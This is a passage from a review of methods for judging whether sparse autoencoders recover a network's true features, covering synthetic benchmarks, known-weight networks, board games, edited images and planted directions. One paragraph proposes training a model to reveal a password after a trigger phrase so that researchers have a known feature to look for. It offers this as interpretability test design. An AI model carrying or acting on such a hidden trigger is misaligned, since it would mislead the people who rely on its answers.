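Synthetic data can also test the scores that researchers use when they don't know the true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five types and seven sparsity levels on SynthSAEBench. He built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests and checked whether they ranked the SAEs in the same order as the ground-truth scores.

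The first was sparse probing. The second, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), switches off the latents most important for recognising one category and measures whether similar categories can still be recognised. The third, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. It then switches off the latents linked to the misleading attribute and measures how much the classifier improves.

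The table shows the rank correlation between each test and matched cosine similarity, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Chanin assumed that the SAEs would learn the 4,096 most common features. He used rarer ones as a control, because a good test should not reward an SAE for features it hasn't learned.

| Test | Latents used or switched off | Common features | Rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
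| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.01 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | +0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | Not tested |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | Not tested |

Sparse probing did best, but it distinguished poorly between good and mediocre SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing was also a weaker guide to F1, with a correlation of −0.22 for single features with 16 latents. Chanin counts a test as successful if it tracks either ground-truth score, which is lenient for anyone who needs latents that are active at the right times.

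TPP scores were almost unrelated to cosine similarity at the usual setting of 10 latents. SCR looked better at that setting, but it scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, with 500 latents switched off, scores on both tests fell as training went on. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

He then repeated the synthetic tests with features that were active more often, less often, or with more variable strength. SCR's correlation among the trained SAEs ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. But each of these panels had only five trained SAEs, and with so few, a rank correlation can easily vary by 0.5 by chance. The perfect SAE's low score is stronger evidence against SCR than this range is.

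The result of the sparse probing control also depended on the data. When features were active more often or varied more in strength, the correlation for rare features rose to between +0.67 and +0.73. A probe could then detect features that had no latent of their own, probably through other latents that tended to be active at the same time. So a good probing score on a real model doesn't show that the SAE has a latent for the concept.

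Automated interpretability and causal editing need real text or a real language model, so Chanin couldn't test them on synthetic data. Instead, he took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled the decoder directions among its latents, leaving the encoder unchanged.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
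| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents are active, so wrong decoder directions don't affect their scores. This helps explain the results Korznikov and colleagues got with random decoder directions. Their encoder could still learn, so good probing scores show only that it learned useful patterns of activity. Chanin also tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder. Its probing score was 0.744, well below the original's, but a researcher who saw only that score might have mistaken the SAE for a weak but working one.

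Noise makes small improvements hard to detect. Chanin ran TPP repeatedly on the same SAE, switching off 50 latents each time. The average score was only 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 to indicate a real difference between SAEs. For a newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 data sets instead of five, a difference of less than 0.01 was enough. Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, training each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

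### Tuning an SAE to the testbed

SynthSAEBench gives precise scores quickly, so researchers can use it to improve SAEs by trial and error. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin had Anthropic's AI model Claude do this with occasional guidance. Within about two days, Claude raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the supervised classifiers, and the cosine similarity from 0.78 to 0.84. A commenter reported that a similar experiment reached an F1 of 0.989 by removing active latents that didn't help the reconstruction.

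SAEs can therefore exceed the original F1 of 0.88, and they can learn to detect these features without labels. But Claude chose its improvements using scores on the same synthetic model used for the final evaluation. Chanin suspects that some of the gain is specific to that model, and another commenter objected to improving a method directly against its test. Spike sorter developers ran the same risk when they tuned their software on SpikeForest.

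Chanin's attempts to confirm the improvements on real language models were inconclusive. SAEBench's scores were noisy and sometimes contradicted one another, and testing a single change properly could cost more than $1,000. One of the main improvements, an encoder that refines its first estimate of which latents are active, appeared to fail on language models at the setting that worked on the synthetic data. At gentler settings, Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise.

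## Building ground truth for features in real networks

Researchers can read every weight and activation of a trained network exactly and repeat any input as often as they like, which nobody can do with brain tissue. But nothing in the network marks which combinations of these values are features, so there is no equivalent of a pipette recording from one neuron. The table lists several ways to obtain at least part of the ground truth.

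| Test | What researchers know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Network built around a known algorithm | The job of each component | Whether ordinary networks are organised like this |
| Network with very few active neurons | Every vector that a layer adds, and when | Whether results carry over to ordinary networks |
| Board-game network | The position on the board after every move | How the network represents the position |
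| Network trained to hold a planted fact or behaviour | What it learned and which inputs call for it | Which directions carry it |
| Inputs with human labels | Which inputs contain a concept | Whether the network treats the concept as one feature |
| Real activations with added directions | Each added direction, its strength and its timing | All the network's own features |

### Networks with known parts

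Tracr, an early tool of this kind, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The compiled weights look unlike trained weights, so InterpBench uses transformers trained to follow the same steps, with a penalty for using any other components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduced AgenticInterpBench, which builds on InterpBench and contains 84 such circuits with 163 annotated components. Its answer key describes what each component does but gives no feature directions, so it suits tests of circuit explanations better than tests of SAEs. The programs are also far simpler than the computations in a language model.

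Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead trained a small language model on children's stories and restricted its neurons. Each of its five layers has a feedforward block with 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active may contribute for any token (a word or word fragment). The block's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad |S| = 8,$$

where $S$ is the set of active neurons, $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is the fixed vector that it adds. This is the sum of directions that an SAE assumes, and here every term is known. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. They scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

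The team trained an SAE on the output of the middle layer, with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, so it could have represented the correct answer. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, but the average similarity between a neuron's vector and the closest latent was 0.465. If the vectors pointed in random directions, the average for 8,192 random latents would be about 0.24. About 3.5% of the model's neurons almost never fire, but leaving them out would raise the SAE's average by less than 0.01.

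A transcoder did much better, with an average similarity of 0.709. It has the same structure as an SAE but predicts the block's output from the block's input, so it also has to learn what makes each neuron fire. It kept its lead when the team changed the number of active latents or the method of limiting them, while the SAE never exceeded 0.469. Since a right answer existed and a related method came closer to it, the SAE's failure came from its task of reconstructing the output alone.

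Ordinary networks aren't limited to eight active neurons per layer, and their neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. Korznikov and colleagues produced such a layer by training 1,024 unrestricted neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse ones. Each original neuron was mainly associated with about 20 of the new neurons, and each new neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones. Researchers could train an SAE on the activity of the mixed neurons and score it against the originals. The imitation is imperfect, with an error of 0.078, but this test would be closer to how SAEs are used in practice.

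### Variables known from outside the network

A transformer trained on transcripts of chess or Othello games must track the board to predict legal moves. Researchers can work out the board position from the transcript and check whether any latent follows it. An early test by Huben (2024) found latents for only 9 of 180 features of an Othello board. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a larger study by Karvonen and colleagues.

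| Method, tested on chess | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear classifiers on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Coverage measures how well single latents identify properties of the board. Board reconstruction selects all latents that indicate a property with a precision of at least 0.95 and predicts the property whenever any of them is active. Board reconstruction can score higher than coverage because several narrow latents may each detect part of a property, just as several pure clusters split from one neuron can together contain most of its spikes. The linear classifiers, which are trained on the true answers, show that the information was available.

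Scores can be misleading even when the true value of a variable is known. In the first layer, where classifiers found little information about the board, SAEs scored 0.52 on reconstruction. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, so a latent could be right without following the game. When the researchers excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01. People also chose which properties to test, and the network may not represent all of them well. For 6 of 15 strategic concepts, even the linear classifiers scored below an F1 of 0.95, so a missing latent may reflect a poorly represented concept.

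For ordinary language models, researchers can calculate reference directions from labelled text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did so for a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right person's name. They knew which names appeared in each sentence and in what order, so they could test whether changing a few SAE latents had the same effect as changing a name or the order of the names. On this test, SAEs with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones, although similar baselines came close to trained SAEs on several common scores. *SAGE* (2024) extends this approach to larger models, including Gemma-2-2B.

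The reference directions are themselves estimates, so they are more like careful manual sorting than a pipette recording. They also cover only the facts the researchers thought to label.

Researchers would have more control if they trained a fact or behaviour into the model themselves. They could teach it to reveal a password after a certain phrase, confirm that it does so, and look for a latent that is active on that phrase and affects the answer. They would know what the model had learned, but training might spread it over many directions or attach it to an existing feature. If an SAE had no latent for it, they could not tell whether the SAE had missed a feature or the network had never formed one. They could use this test to check when a latent is active and what it does, but not whether its direction is correct.

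### Images that differ in one attribute

A latent may track a concept across a set of photographs only because it responds to something that tends to appear with the concept. To separate the two, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of images that differ in one labelled attribute. They took photographs that people had already annotated and altered them with an image-editing model, for example adding spots to a plain-breasted bird or removing an umbrella from a street scene. They checked the results with a classifier and by hand.

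They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. To match latents to an attribute, they chose the latent whose activity best followed the label in the original photographs, removed the images it accounted for, and found the best latent for the rest. They repeated this for up to three latents and treated the attribute as detected if any of them was active. This method therefore doesn't penalize an SAE for splitting an attribute across two or three latents if together they track the attribute well.

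The edited pairs then test the match. If $\Delta$ is the share of pairs in which an attribute's latents turn on, minus the share in which they turn off, the score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}}.$$

Suppose the edit replaces a solid breast with a spotted one. The latents for "spotted" turn on in 60% of pairs and off in 5%, while those for "solid" turn off in 50% and on in 10%. Subtracting the off rate from the on rate gives 0.55 for "spotted" and −0.40 for "solid". The score is the difference between these two values, 0.95 out of a possible 2. For the street scenes, where the edit only removes an object, the maximum is 1.

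Untrained SAEs and random activity scored close to zero. But an untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one of three existing measures, and the other two barely separated the untrained SAE from the trained ones on the bird photographs.

The pairs also exposed false matches. For TopK SAEs trained on birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger SAE has more latents to choose from, and some will follow an attribute for the wrong reason. For example, a latent for a species with a spotted breast would match the label "spotted" well but might not respond when another species gets spots. However, the score stayed fairly stable for JumpReLU SAEs on birds, and it improved up to 2,048 latents for Matryoshka SAEs on the street scenes.

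Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the labels limit the test. If annotators record only "spotted" and the vision model distinguishes fine spots from coarse ones, an SAE that represents the distinction correctly may lose points. An edit could also change something nobody labelled. As in a paired recording, a latent that matches no label might be a real feature or a spurious one.

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses labels differently, to test discovery. The researchers train the SAE without labels, then count how many labelled classes it has found. Even a simple SAE found more classes than older methods that reconstructed about equally well. Principal component analysis, for example, had no component for toilets. This supports using SAEs to look for candidate features, though finding a class that people recognise doesn't show that the vision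 model uses it.

### Known directions in real activations

Nobody appears to have published a study that adds known directions to a real network's activations and trains an SAE on the result, which would be the closest equivalent of a hybrid recording. The nearest work, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024), tests whether GPT-2 small responds the same way to real activations and to artificial ones built from an SAE's latents.

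Researchers moved a real activation in an early layer towards a target in small steps and noted when the last layer changed most abruptly. This happened at step 41 on average when the target was another real activation, and at step 52 when it was a random point with the same overall statistics. When the target was a combination of latents chosen only to match how often the real ones are active, it happened at step 50. When the combination also matched the angles between latents, it happened at step 43.

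But even with these best imitations, small disturbances affected the network more than they do with real activations, where they have little effect. Combining plausible directions at plausible strengths therefore doesn't guarantee a plausible activation. The problem should be smaller if researchers add only one or two directions to a real activation, but a weak addition could then have little effect, just as other small disturbances do.

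#### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration, not a published experiment. It alters the activations of Gemma-2-2B's middle layer, which have 2,304 dimensions:

$$x'(t) = x(t) + \sum_{k} a_k(t)\, u_k.$$

Here $x(t)$ is the real activation at token $t$, $u_k$ is an added direction of length 1, and $a_k(t)$ is its strength, which is zero for most tokens. The SAE has 16,384 latents, about 100 of them active at a time, and trains on 500 million tokens.

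| Choice | Value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | 200 in each of five versions | About 1% of the number of latents, but 1,000 test cases in total |
| How often active | From one token in 100 to one in 100,000, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale | About 0.3 added directions active per token; the rarest occurs 5,000 times |
| Strength | 3% to 30% of the activation's typical length | About 1.4 to 14 times the background |
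| Timing | 50 independent, 50 tied to existing concepts, 50 in parent-and-child pairs, 50 in pairs that often coincide | Can reveal mixing, absorption and merges |

**Strength.** If 100 equally strong features at right angles made up an activation, each would have a tenth of its length, which falls inside the chosen range. Whether an SAE can detect an added direction depends on how much the real activations already vary along it:

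$$\text{SNR}_k = \frac{a_k}{\text{standard deviation of } u_k \cdot x}.$$

If the activations varied equally in all directions, the background in any one direction would be $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 2%, of their length. A direction with a tenth of their length would then have an SNR of 4.8. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so researchers should measure the SNR for each direction.

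A rare feature can be hard to detect reliably even when its SNR is high. With a Gaussian background, about 0.135% of tokens exceed three standard deviations by chance. If a direction is active once in 100,000 tokens, a threshold at that level produces about 135 false alarms for every true event. Researchers should therefore train a classifier on the feature's true timing to learn how accurately it can be detected, as Harris and colleagues did for tetrodes.

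**Directions.** Random directions barely overlap in so many dimensions, so features added along them would be unusually easy to separate from the network's other features. Half of the added directions could instead have a similarity of about 0.5 to the direction of a concept that researchers have located with labelled text. Copying directions from an existing SAE would favour SAEs of the same type, just as tests built from Kilosort's own units may favour Kilosort.

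If the added directions switched on at random, their timing would be unrelated to the text, so researchers can make each one switch on more often when a particular concept is present. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of tokens, and an added direction is active in 30% of those tokens and 0.1% of the others. About three quarters of the direction's activity then coincides with the concept, and the correlation between the two is 0.47. If an SAE mixes them into one latent, that latent will respond to the concept even when the added direction is absent, and researchers can count how often this happens.

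**The SAE's own assumptions.** So far, every added feature is a fixed direction that simply adds to the rest, which is what an SAE assumes. A good result would therefore be a best case. Some features should break the assumption, for example by changing direction slightly with context, as a neuron's spike changes shape during a burst. Others could lie on a circle,

$$a\,(\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; v),$$

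with seven possible angles $\theta$. This is not far-fetched, because *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Engels and colleagues that found circular arrangements for the days of the week in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Two directions are enough to describe the circle, but an SAE might use a separate latent for each day. One-to-one matching would count that as a failure, so researchers would also have to score groups of latents.

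A latent can have the right direction but fail to activate when its feature is present. In a toy experiment by Bal (2026), also covered in the review, 22 features had latents with a similarity above 0.90. In a deliberately degraded SAE, up to 17 of those latents never activated when their feature was present. Researchers should report similarity, precision and recall separately. They could also fix the added directions at their true values and train only the encoder, to distinguish errors in direction from errors in when latents activate.

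An SAE trained on the unaltered activations serves as a control. Its latent closest to a random added direction should have a similarity of only about 0.08 to that direction, by chance. If the other SAEs recover half of the 1,000 directions, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points overall and 6 for each type of timing. In their tests of random baselines, Korznikov and colleagues trained a larger SAE on as many tokens in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so the six SAEs here should take three days or less.

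An SAE could recover every added direction even if the network uses none of them. SAEs also assign latents to directions that hardly affect the network's output. According to the review, Braun and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with 593 latents clustered around one direction. Replacing that direction's values after the first token hardly changed the output, and an SAE trained to preserve the output had only two latents around it.

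Researchers could give an added direction a role by freezing the layers below it and training the later ones to produce a particular word whenever it is active. They would then know the direction, when it is active and what effect it has. But they would have designed this feature themselves, and nobody knows whether the features a network learns by itself are as tidy.

### Does a network have one correct set of features?

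Neurons exist whether or not anyone sorts their spikes, so a unit that merges two neurons is wrong whatever its intended use. A network, however, may have no single correct list of features for an SAE to find. If so, a planted-feature test would still measure how well SAEs recover planted features, but its error rates would have no clear meaning for the other latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs of different sizes find the same basic units. When they took latents from a large SAE that had no close counterpart in a smaller one and added them to it, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error fell by about 10%, so its original set of latents was incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a large SAE for GPT-2. This second SAE explained 55% of the variation among those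 directions, using about four of its 2,304 latents for each. Many of the large SAE's latents therefore seem to be combinations of simpler parts.

This is good evidence that neither SAE had found a complete list of indivisible features. It is weaker evidence that no such list exists, because the penalty on activity favors combining features that often occur together. The second experiment also left 45% of the variation unexplained and covered only directions, not how the network uses them.

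SAE features also differ between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B from different random starts, and only 30% of the features were shared. They saw the same problem in three language models, and it was worse for TopK SAEs than for the older ReLU type. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

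How much the runs disagree depends on the SAE. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the 3,072 latents in a GPT-2 SAE had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7 in a second run. That SAE was small, but the models and matching rules also differed, so size may not be the whole explanation.

Such disagreement does not necessarily mean that a network lacks definite features. Spike sorters can disagree about most of the units in a recording, even though the tissue contains definite neurons. Similarly, the Sparse Transformer's SAE did poorly even though the researchers knew every vector.

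Later studies suggest that some of the disagreement is superficial. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work the review summarises, found that the latents that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other latents have weak individual effects but tend to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces in each run. Two runs can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, so that every latent differs. For such features, the correct answer may be the subspace, and perhaps an SAE should be scored as correct if it finds that subspace, whichever axes it uses.

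Results can also look stable only because the runs share a starting point. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found this in a type of SAE with a reputation for consistent results. Its advantage in consistency disappeared when the runs started independently. Barnett and colleagues' *k*-means sorter had looked perfectly stable for a similar reason.

Splits are harder to judge in SAEs than in spike sorting. A sorter's split is always an error, whereas a larger SAE that replaces one latent for apostrophes with several for different contexts may have found a real distinction. But Makelov and colleagues showed that an SAE's training objective can favour splits even when there is nothing to distinguish. Their data were two round clouds of points, so two latents were the natural answer. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still had a lower combined loss, counting reconstruction error and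 activity, than the best pair.

When a feature splits into several latents, researchers can test the split by changing each latent separately. If the network handles apostrophes in contractions differently from those in possessives, changing the latent for each should have different effects. If the effects are the same, the split doesn't help explain what the network does. Makelov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the order of two names, a simple two-way distinction, was spread over at least ten latents. The review identifies no study that has established separate roles for these latents.

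A merge can also be correct. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the network may represent them as one. An SAE with a single latent for both would describe the network accurately but score worse against a list of human concepts. In a paired recording, a merge is always an error, because the two neurons are separate cells however often they fire together.

Some researchers define ground truth mathematically. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) sets out a statistical model of activations in which the true features have an exact meaning, and gives conditions under which they can be identified. A proof cannot establish whether the activations of a real language model meet those conditions.

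Others look for units in the network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple components and varied the number available from half to four times the original. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas comparable transcoders used more latents as more were made available. If the units were real, we would expect their count not to depend on the researcher's settings. But the team has tried this on only one language model, and found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically.
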